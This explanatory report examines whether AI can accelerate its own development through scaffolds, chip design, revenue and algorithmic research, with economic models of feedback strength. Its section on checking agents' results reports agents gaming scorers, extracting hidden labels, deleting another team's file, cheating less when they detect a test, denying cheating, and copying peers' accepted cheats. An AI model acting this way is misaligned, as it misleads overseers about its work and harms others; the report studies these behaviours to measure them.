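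Scaffold improvements can still help when the model changes, because some of them, such as a tool that edits part of a file, are useful to almost any model. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks in the Darwin Gödel Machine's final scaffold, compared with 19 per cent in the starting scaffold. OpenAI's o3-mini improved from 23 to 33 per cent.

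Other changes suit how a particular model behaves, such as how much it explores before acting. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* that a scaffold tuned for one model often performs worse with another, because models differ in how they use tools and how they fail. Developers therefore have to repeat much of the tuning for each new model, as *RRSI* (2026) points out.

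A newer model can also make a scaffold's gains unnecessary. In the ARC-AGI-3 experiment, Opus 4.8 scored 59.3 with a scaffold called VISTA when it could edit only its memory, and 18 points more when it could also write its own skills and tools. VISTA's developers had already reported perfect scores on the same 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5.0. The two tests may have allowed different numbers of moves, but the extra skills and tools could not have improved on the newer model's perfect scores.

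## Chips and revenue as slower return paths

Rewriting an agent's scaffolding improves the agent without requiring new chips. AI can also help its successors by giving them more or better chips, but people then have to manufacture the chips, find power for them and pay for them.

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops. In the *software loop*, AI finds better algorithms, training data and ways of using a finished model. In the *chip-technology loop*, AI designs better chips, taking over research now done at companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC, and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits. In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots build more chips. Revenue helps to pay for all three loops.

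Forethought expects the software loop to start first, followed by chips and then production. Software research happens on computers that AI companies already control, and the companies can train models on their own code and past experiments. Most of the equivalent material for chips belongs to other firms. Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), a Chinese industry overview aimed at investors, calls this data the main barrier in AI chip design. Production comes last because it also requires machines that can do physical work. The delays grow in the same order, since a company can use a new algorithm sooner than a new chip, and a new chip sooner than a new factory.

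All three loops have a lot of room left. Davidson and colleagues calculate that physics allows ordinary chips about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, roughly three million times what current chips achieve. For production, they suppose that AI takes a hundred times its present share of electricity and that solar power on Earth raises the total supply 3,000-fold, which together allow 300,000 times as much computing. Their software estimate is the largest, about 10¹³-fold, but also the least certain. It starts from a guess at how much computation a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, and it ranges from 10⁹-fold to 10¹⁷-fold. These estimates are upper limits, so they don't show how quickly any loop could approach them.

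### The dispute over AlphaChip

Google has used AI to lay out its own chips since 2020. Its AlphaChip system arranges *macros*, large blocks such as memory arrays, whose placement affects a chip's speed, size and power use. It places them on a grid one at a time and is trained with reinforcement learning to keep wiring short and crowding low. Google trains and runs Gemini on its own chips, called TPUs, so better layouts can in turn help AI research.

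*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports that Google used 10 AlphaChip layouts in one TPU generation, 15 in the next and 25 in the one after, with a growing advantage over human designers. In a blind internal test on 20 blocks, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. All three researchers helped to invent AlphaChip, and Google's licences prevent it from publishing the full comparison.

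In *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) found that AlphaChip did worse than both human experts and simulated annealing, a decades-old search method that tries random changes and gradually stops accepting those that make the result worse. Goldie and colleagues objected that the first tests had skipped AlphaChip's training on earlier chips, used a twentieth as many processes to gather experience, and stopped too soon. Cheng and colleagues then repeated the work with Google's released pre-trained model, about ten times as many of those processes, twice as many training rounds and more modern designs. Human experts and simulated annealing still did better, with far less computing.

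Both sides may be right about their own test cases. Google measured AlphaChip on private TPU blocks that resemble its training data, while the critics used public designs. (Kahng also has a stake, as senior author of the earlier program that Google claimed AlphaChip beat.) Google's continued use of the layouts is decent evidence that they are good, since it is unlikely to compromise a multi-billion-dollar chip to support a research paper. But the feedback depends on how much better the layouts are than the best alternative. If annealing would have produced an equally good TPU, AlphaChip added little to Gemini's computing power.

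### OpenAI's Jalapeño chip

Language models now help with more of the design. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, a chip developed with Broadcom for running trained models. The company reported that the project took nine months from initial design to *tape-out*, when the finished design goes to the factory, and that its own models had sped up parts of the work. HotHardware's *OpenAI And Broadcom Reveal Jalapeño AI Chip* puts the usual time for such a chip at two to three years.

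In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months because they start from when the first team members were hired. OpenAI was between 1.5 and 4 times as fast as usual, depending on which figures one compares. How much AI contributed to this speedup is unknown. Shan and colleagues accept that AI helped, but also credit heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team.

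OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI assistance had shrunk two of the main types of circuit in its Jalapeño chip by 8 and 10 per cent, leaving room for more computing power. OpenAI reports in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it was compared with. Most of that advantage probably comes from the overall architecture, since circuits a tenth smaller can't account for it. Shan and colleagues think Nvidia's newer Rubin chips are the fairer comparison. Jalapeño still produced more per megawatt than Rubin, but about the same per dollar.

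AI also wrote many of the chip's *kernels*, the programs that carry out a model's basic operations on particular hardware. For selected parts of one model, OpenAI found that AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as its human experts' kernels. Its coding agent also helped the team get three models outside the original plan running well in two months. A new chip is of little use until someone writes this software, so the time saved matters. The speed gains can't continue for long, though. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, if kernels already achieve half of what the hardware can do, no rewriting can more than double their speed.

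Some start-ups claim much more. Architect Labs announced in August that its AI had designed and verified an AI chip in under two weeks, from a specification written by two people. So far the design runs on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can reconfigure to imitate other chips. TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026) reports another company's claim about a processor core. People chose 25 test programs for that project and let the agents tune their designs on ten of them. If results like these hold up in manufactured chips, design will become much faster, and fabrication will make up much more of the wait for new hardware.

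### Fabrication and power

OpenAI sent Jalapeño's design for manufacture in November 2025, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027. Designing the chip faster would not have shortened that wait of about two years. OpenAI's engineers have a simulator that predicts the chip's performance to within 5 per cent, which makes it a better substitute for the chip than drug developers have for a patient. It helps them find mistakes and write software before the chip arrives, but it can't run the company's research agents.

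An improved algorithm can run on every suitable chip a company owns, while an improved chip design affects only the chips made afterwards. Chips can also be specialised. OpenAI's Jalapeño is not designed for training, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) notes that the company still depends heavily on Nvidia. Jalapeño can help training indirectly by taking over other work from chips that can also train models.

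The chips then need electricity. According to Shan and colleagues, data-centre power limits OpenAI more than money or floor space does. Connecting a site to the grid often takes longer than building it, and some operators install gas turbines instead. Better chips partly relieve this shortage, because chips that do 1.5 times as much work per watt let a site do 50% more computing without a new power line.

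None of these projects changes how factories make chips. AI's clearest contribution to chip production so far is attracting money that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months.

### Sales and investors' expectations

When OpenAI announced Jalapeño, it described the financial loop as a flywheel in which better infrastructure leads to better models, the models bring in customers and revenue, and the revenue pays for more infrastructure. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this loop already exists within individual AI companies, whether or not AI has changed the growth of the whole economy.

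Anthropic's sales covered about 97 per cent of its operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, and operating expenses of $17.5 billion. The expenses included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand.

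OpenAI relies on investors much more. Its revenue for the same quarter was $10 billion, almost three times that of a year before (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion. These figures imply costs of about $20.9 billion, of which sales covered slightly less than half. The true share may be lower, because *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) describes the losses as adjusted, which usually means that they leave out some costs. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI is raising more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

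Anthropic's plans also depend on expectations of future growth. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and about six times the $147 billion it had in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Continued rapid growth could cover the commitments, but revenue growth slowed from 144 per cent in the second quarter to 47 per cent in the third.

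The stock market has since supplied more money. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, proposed selling 801 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised $56 billion to $63 billion. The Associated Press put the final offering at about $81 billion, more than twice Anthropic's sales in the first nine months of the year. Suppliers also raise outside money. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI build-out.

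Sales depend mostly on what current models can do, while investment depends mostly on what investors think later models will do. Investors can therefore pay for chips years before there are models that can earn the money back, but they can also lose confidence when nothing about the models has changed. Mowshowitz reads recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan. If he is right, investors are partly paying for a feedback loop they expect to get stronger, and their money helps strengthen it.

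A more capable model doesn't always bring in proportionately more revenue. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Mowshowitz links Anthropic's slower growth partly to customers' dislike of several Claude models and to an impressive competitor from OpenAI. Some of the revenue a company gains from a better model comes from its rivals, so the loop is probably weaker for the industry than for the leading company.

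More revenue also doesn't buy proportionately more computing power. Anthropic blamed its third-quarter loss mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments, which Nolan reports cost significantly more than compute under multi-year deals. When factories and power supplies can't expand quickly, part of any extra spending goes to higher prices.

Money also buys staff and data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that staff numbers at frontier laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. Huxiu describes start-ups that turn feedback from chip engineering, which is hard to get, into training exercises for models and sell them to AI companies. Revenue from a chatbot can therefore pay for some of the data that the chip-technology loop lacks.

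### If software progress needs more chips

These loops are the part of AI research most like drug discovery or the A-Lab's chemistry, because AI speeds up the design, but people still have to wait for a slow physical process.

The further AI can improve software with the chips it already has, the less the wait for new chips matters. Davidson and colleagues describe one kind of intelligence explosion that needs only better software, another that also needs AI-designed chips, and a third that needs AI to expand chip production as well. In the first, new chips would help, but progress wouldn't stop if they arrived late.

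Cunningham and colleagues note that algorithmic progress has so far depended on growing amounts of compute, and that shortages of power or capital may slow that growth. In their model the financial loops add to the software loop, so together they could sustain an acceleration that neither could sustain alone. But the supply of chips could also limit the software loop. If each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes experiments on twice as many chips as the last, then with the stock of chips doubling every seven months, efficiency could double only every seven months, however good the AI researchers became. A delay in building factories or power stations would then delay software progress too.

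## How much of each improvement survives into the next model

More chips let a company run more experiments, but a successful experiment speeds up research only after several more steps, and part of the gain can be lost at each one. Researchers repeat the experiment, in case the result was luck, and test the change on larger models. They combine it with other changes, train a new model, evaluate it and give it to staff, who must work out what to use it for.

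These losses multiply. Suppose 80 per cent of an average gain survives repetition, 50 per cent of that survives the move to larger models, 70 per cent of what remains survives combination with other changes, and 80 per cent of that survives adoption. Then about 22 per cent of the gain reaches the researchers. These percentages are illustrative, and the real ones surely vary a lot between findings.

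### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Anthropic published the study in which its agents far outperformed two human researchers on a problem in AI safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues describe it in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The problem was how to train a strong model when all the labels come from a weaker one, much as people may have to supervise AI systems more able than themselves. The weak teacher had half a billion parameters and the student four billion. The student had to predict which of two chat replies was better.

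The researchers tuned four existing methods for seven days and closed 23 per cent of the gap between the teacher's result and the student's result with correct labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five days at about $22 per agent-hour, closed 97 per cent. The comparison was uneven because the agents started from the researchers' code and worked a combined 800 hours, several times the researchers' working time, but cheap extra hours are one advantage of using agents.

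The agents designed their own experiments and shared findings through a forum. People gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as training the student on its own predictions, and made slower progress.

The 97 per cent is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit answers to a scoring program as often as they liked. In extreme cases, an agent trained the same method from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result. Agents also worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones.

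Results on other data are more informative. Wen and colleagues applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding, adjusting the settings but not the methods. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic's Jack Clark, reports that the best method closed 94 per cent of the gap in mathematics and 47 per cent in coding, where this was still twice the human baseline's result. The other method worked in mathematics but failed in coding, because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much weaker for code.

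The team then tried one of the top methods, which had closed 78 per cent of the gap in the original experiment, on Claude Sonnet 4 using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the larger model's preferences too crudely, by making it choose between two replies without reasoning first. The attempt shows that moving a finding to a large model can take substantial extra work, though one failure can't show how often agents' findings still work on full-size models.

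Good ideas can also fail in small experiments. In the same study, methods based on reinforcement learning mostly failed because the models were too weak, and these methods might succeed with stronger ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that past algorithmic gains also depended on scale. A company that tries everything on small models first will discard some useful ideas, and later checks won't recover them.

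### Why agents' results need checking

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates for more of the models.

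| Model | Runs with cheating (per cent) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

The test has only 25 scenarios, each repeated five times, so the rates are imprecise. The true rate for Opus 5.5 could plausibly be between 1.2 and 7.8 per cent.

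Even a low rate of cheating matters when a company looks only at the runs that seem to have worked. Suppose a run without cheating finds an improvement 5 per cent of the time, while a run in which the agent cheats always appears to find one. If an agent cheats in 4.1 per cent of runs, 46 per cent of its apparent improvements are false, compared with 14 per cent at Astra's rate of 0.8 per cent.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating inflated models' scores on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, 22 models passed 41.5 per cent of the tasks, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more under them. Models may cheat more on hacking tasks than in ordinary research.

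A model may also cheat less when it detects that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment that gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. Low cheating rates on public tests may therefore understate how often models cheat in unsupervised research.

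Asking an agent whether it cheated is unreliable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Asking another agent to repeat the work can also fail if the two agents share their findings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had passed as acceptable work, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 34 per cent when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. The habit also carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

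Anthropic's agents shared a forum of this kind. The forum helps good ideas spread, but it also means that nine agents reporting the same result may all be repeating one agent's mistake. A better check than their agreement is to re-run the experiment on data that none of them has seen, with a person or a separate program in control.

### Combining changes and reviewing the code

A finding that holds up still has to work alongside everyone else's changes. Two changes that each cut training time by 10 per cent won't cut it by 19 per cent together if both remove the same waste. A change that improves one skill can damage another. Nathan Lambert writes in Interconnects that over 90 per cent of the difficulty of good post-training lies in gaining the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially without harming the model elsewhere.

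Someone also has to check the code, and Anthropic's engineers now merge about eight times as much of it as in 2024. If reviewing colleagues' changes took a tenth of an engineer's week then, it would take four fifths of the week now at the same reading speed, and another doubling of output would require more hours than the week has. The engineers would then have to read less carefully, merge less, or let an AI do some of the reading.

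Anthropic chose the last option. Its Claude reviewer caught a third of the past website bugs it was tested on, which is a real improvement because skilled engineers had missed all of them. But Anthropic says engineers wrote that code, and Claude may be worse at finding mistakes in code written by another copy of itself, since both could overlook the same things. People also notice a website bug because something breaks, whereas a bug in an experiment may only make a useless method look slightly good, and nobody may ever find out.

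The records of what agents did are even longer than the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The first search, by an AI agent, covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts automatically and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. The larger search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, but the reliability of that result depends on how well Claude read the transcripts.

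Ideas have been easier to check than code or transcripts. Understanding and verifying the agents' methods took Wen and colleagues far less time than inventing them would have. They expect this to change if companies reward agents only for results, because the agents may then find methods that work but that nobody understands.

### From a new model to faster research

It is hard to tell how much any single finding contributed to a trained model. A frontier model includes many changes, and retraining it without one of them would usually cost too much.

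Evaluation is also becoming less certain. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, where the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice it made in 43 per cent of the transcripts, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. If the model is more careful in tests than at work, researchers will find some of its faults only after they have started to rely on it.

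Staff then need time to change how they work. Claude's share of Anthropic's merged code took about 15 months to rise from a few per cent to more than 80 per cent. One employee said they had relied heavily on Claude for about a year but had stopped writing code only five months earlier. Some of that delay was spent waiting for better models, and some was probably spent learning what to delegate.

Even researchers who learn to delegate may run out of tasks to assign. Lambert points out that a researcher gains a lot from running three or four agents at once, but only some people get more out of 30 or 40, and few could think of 300 or 400 tasks a day. So a model that could do all of those tasks would speed up research less than its abilities suggest.

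### Better at benchmarks, but not at broader work

The new model may also have improved at the wrong things. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish a *narrow* capability, finding improvements to algorithms, from a *broad* one, doing other economically valuable work. The software loop needs only the narrow capability to improve, so AI could keep getting better at optimising AI benchmarks while its usefulness elsewhere rises slowly.

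Suppose each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI 10 per cent better at finding the next improvement, while its gains in broader work start at 10 per cent and halve with each doubling, as in Chalmers's illustration. Efficiency could keep doubling, perhaps faster and faster, but broader work would never improve by more than about 21 per cent in total. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is possible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks, whereas broader skills may need data that is hard to get.

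Narrow skill may produce only narrow progress in AI research, which would be a more serious problem for the feedback loop. Agents might keep improving benchmark scores but never find the ideas that would let a model learn efficiently in an unfamiliar setting or judge which research is worth doing. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to raise benchmark scores might discover a way for models to learn from very few examples and keep learning while in use, which would help with almost any kind of work.

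### Whether stronger models lose less

Lambert calls the process "lossy self-improvement" and expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential. In his view, agents are good at improving one score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together across many measures. Extra copies of similar models tend to produce similar ideas. People will also keep deciding who gets computing power, since a company is unlikely to let AI systems run billions of dollars' worth of experiments on their own.

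In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, agents tended to converge on similar ideas. Giving nine agents different starting directions was a simple remedy that largely prevented this, but it may not work for thousands.

Progress still compounds if each generation loses a fixed share of its gain. If each generation would have been 20 per cent better and half of that gain is lost, progress compounds at 10 per cent per generation. Lambert's forecast of linear progress therefore requires the share lost to grow over time. His reasons for expecting this are that adding more agents causes more repetition and that leading models are becoming more complex to build.

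The surviving share could also rise as models improve, since a stronger model can repeat experiments more carefully, review code better and need less supervision. If each share in the earlier illustration rose by a tenth, for example from 80 to 88 per cent, about 33 per cent of a gain would survive instead of 22. Anthropic suggests that even research judgement may be another ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

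The cheating rates give this reply some support, as Opus 5.5's rate was less than a third of Opus 5's. But greater ability doesn't automatically make a model more honest. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* quotes AISI's conclusion that training methods strongly affect cheating, so companies may have to work on this loss directly.

An AI company could settle much of the disagreement by tracking a few hundred of its agents' findings from the first result to the next model and recording how much of each gain survived each step. The results would favour the reply to Lambert if later models kept more of the gain on similar findings, and Lambert if the share that survived fell as the company added agents. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produced, and they propose randomised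 trials of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. These trials would include the time people spend checking the model's work and learning to use it.

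## How strong the feedback must be to keep accelerating

Gains that reach the next model can give research a one-off speed-up or a lasting faster rate. Suppose a company doubles its algorithmic efficiency every year. If a new model finds six months' worth of improvements overnight and then nothing more, the company stays half a doubling ahead of where it would have been, but the next doubling still takes a year. If the model instead keeps the company working twice as fast, the company completes ten doublings instead of five over five years.

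Now suppose each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before: 12 months, then 10.8, then 9.7. After five years the company has made only between six and seven doublings, and it needs about eight years to overtake a company that doubles steadily every six months. But the infinite series of doublings would be complete in ten years. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, provided that the company isn't also adding staff or chips.

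### A model in which ideas get harder to find

Economists often model research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, with *A* for algorithmic efficiency and *R* for research effort, it is

$$\dot A = R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where Ȧ is the speed at which efficiency rises. The exponent λ is usually below one, because people working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. At λ = 0.6, twice the effort gives about 1.5 times the progress. A positive β means that ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.25, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 16 per cent unless effort rises.

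With a fixed number of human researchers, efficiency therefore grows more and more slowly. Its growth rate stays steady only if research effort keeps growing, and efficiency then grows λ/β times as fast as effort. Economists call the model *semi-endogenous* because progress comes from research inside the model, but growth in the number of researchers has to come from outside.

AI changes this by letting efficiency supply the researchers. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) divides research effort into labour *L* and experiment compute *E*:

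$$R = L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose that AI does all the labour and the stock of chips stays the same. Doubling efficiency then lets the same chips do twice the work, so *L* grows in proportion to *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot A \propto A^{1+\lambda\alpha-\beta}$$

Growth speeds up if this exponent is above one, which requires λα to be greater than β. In other words, the return to software research, *r* = λα/β, must be greater than one.

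At Forethought's central values (λ = 0.6, α = 0.5, β = 0.25), *r* is 1.2 and each doubling of efficiency takes 3.4 per cent less time than the last. At that rate, the doubling time halves only after 20 doublings, by which point efficiency has risen a millionfold.

### Estimates of the return to research

Forethought started from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, then made several adjustments.

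| Adjustment | Estimate of *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training and scaffolding bring further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to write algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns diminish further by 2030 | 1.2 |

The last figure is close to the first only because large adjustments in both directions nearly cancel. The first adjustment, a factor of 2, is a compromise between the 1.7 suggested by small machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. With everything else unchanged, using 1.7 gives a final *r* of 1.02, and using 2.5 gives 1.5. Forethought allows for an *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, which gives a chance of about 60 per cent that progress accelerates at first.

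Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill (2025) got mixed results in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates of the return to that effort were above one in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but very uncertain. They then measured effort by OpenAI's growth from 2022 to 2025, giving compute spending two thirds of the weight and staff one third. Compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold. Efficiency in language models rose about threefold a year, slightly more slowly than the combined effort, so the return was about 0.96.

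These figures come from years when chips and staff grew together. If chips stop growing, Ho and Whitfill's simplest model cuts every estimate to a third of its value, which puts them all below one. Forethought's adjustment for the same problem cut its estimate by only a quarter. With the larger cut, Forethought's calculation would give about 0.5, so the two disagree mainly about how well extra labour can make up for a lack of new chips.

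The measures of research effort are poor. Counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which draw heavily on work in computer vision. A measure based on OpenAI's staff and chips leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimated return.

Automation could speed up software progress substantially even if *r* is below one. Forethought expects full automation to make this progress about 8 times faster initially, with a range from 2 to 32, before any feedback from the resulting improvements. Suppose software had been doubling every three months before automation and *r* is only 0.6, so that each doubling takes about 15 per cent longer than the last. With an initial 8-fold speed-up, the next 15 doublings would take about 18 months instead of 45. This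 initial speed-up is a large part of why Forethought gives a 60 per cent chance that software alone will produce more than three years of AI progress in one year.

A return above one would not last for ever, either. Forethought assumes that *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limits. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below one after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach those limits, and progress then slows.

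Jones's equation also has no limit on how many researchers can work at once. It implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) adds such a limit, which rises as people or AI systems find better ways to divide and combine research work, such as Anthropic's agent teams.

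If this limit rises as fast as the supply of AI researchers, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than that supply but faster than the technology itself, the explosion still happens, but later. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate just once. So in Trammell's model, a return above one no longer guarantees an explosion, though a return below one still rules it out on fixed inputs. He suggests testing when extra agents stop helping by giving larger and larger groups of them the same problem, such as the NanoGPT speedrun, for a fixed time.

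### Multiplying the links of the loop

Most of these models treat better software as more copies of an AI researcher. Ho and Whitfill point out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably achieve little. Cunningham and colleagues include capability in the feedback loop, so that more efficient algorithms produce a more capable model, which then finds algorithmic improvements faster.

They measure each link by its elasticity, written ε, with the output as the first subscript and the input as the second. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it. With *C* for capability, and with training compute and human labour fixed, acceleration requires

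$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term is the direct effect of past progress on new progress, which is 1 − β in Jones's equation. Suppose it is 0.5. If 1 per cent more efficiency gives 2 per cent more capability, and 1 per cent more capability speeds up improvement by 0.2 per cent, the loop adds 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The total is 0.9, which is less than 1, so growth slows down. If either link were 50 per cent stronger, the total would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. If either link were zero, the loop would add nothing, however strong the other was.

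To use real data, Cunningham and colleagues combine staff, experiments and AI labour into a single research effort *R*. In Jones's symbols, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\times\varepsilon_{R,C}\times\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

One estimate of the first factor, the return to research, comes from comparing growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year, as do research staff and chips, so the return is about 1.

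The last factor comes from how the Epoch Capabilities Index rises with training compute. Capability, defined as the exponential of the index, has an elasticity of about 6.5 with respect to training compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points to the index. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

The remaining factor, how much a more capable model adds to research effort, must exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154. Each extra ECI point must therefore raise research effort by about 15 per cent (nearly 17 per cent with exact compounding). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

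The actual figure seems to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown any uplift from AI. If uplift has since risen from nothing to the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, each point added about 9 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold uplift.

At 9 per cent a point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. That is too weak to sustain acceleration, but it could still keep efficiency growing faster for as long as staff and chips keep growing. Each gain in efficiency leads to a further gain 0.56 times as large, and so on, for a total of 2.3 times the first gain. If these elasticities held, efficiency would eventually grow 2.3 times as fast as it would without the loop. If staff and chips stopped growing, progress would gradually slow.

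### How far to trust the 9 per cent

Changing one input can reverse the result. Cunningham and colleagues use a figure of threefold growth in efficiency from a 2024 study of pretraining, but they also cite a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth across the whole process of building a model. Substituting that estimate alone gives a return to research of 2.1 and a loop strength of about 1.2, above the threshold. But research effort has probably grown faster as well, since OpenAI's use of inference for coding has risen steeply, and faster growth in effort lowers the estimated return.

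The fourfold uplift probably overstates the loop's strength. It is self-reported and covers what people produce, while research also depends on chips. Salaries make up about a third of the cost of training frontier models, by one estimate. If labour contributes a third of research effort, even a true fourfold uplift raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 per cent a point.

Another way to estimate this link is to ask how many extra copies of an AI researcher a better model is worth. Figures from 2023 imply that one ECI point is worth roughly 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by inference's share of research spending. At 30 per cent, inference would have to take about half of research spending to reach the threshold, and at 15 per cent even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Companies have not published inference's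 share of their research spending, and the 2023 figures may not apply to today's agents.

Cunningham and colleagues nevertheless think the effect of each point is increasing. Moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity a good deal, while the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had almost no effect. An average over 16 points hides this increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17 per cent a point, just above the threshold. They therefore don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and they argue that the gain per point is more important to track than almost any other measurement.

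The strength of the feedback will be hard to track. Developers in METR's study misjudged their own speed by a factor of about 1.5, so a survey could easily miss a 15 per cent difference between two models.

### Growth spurts

The loop can also pass the threshold for a while and then weaken. In Cunningham and colleagues' example of a growth spurt, training needs two processes and AI can improve only one of them. The elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to that process's efficiency equals the process's share of total compute. If the share starts at one half, it falls to a quarter when the process becomes three times as efficient and to an eleventh at ten times.

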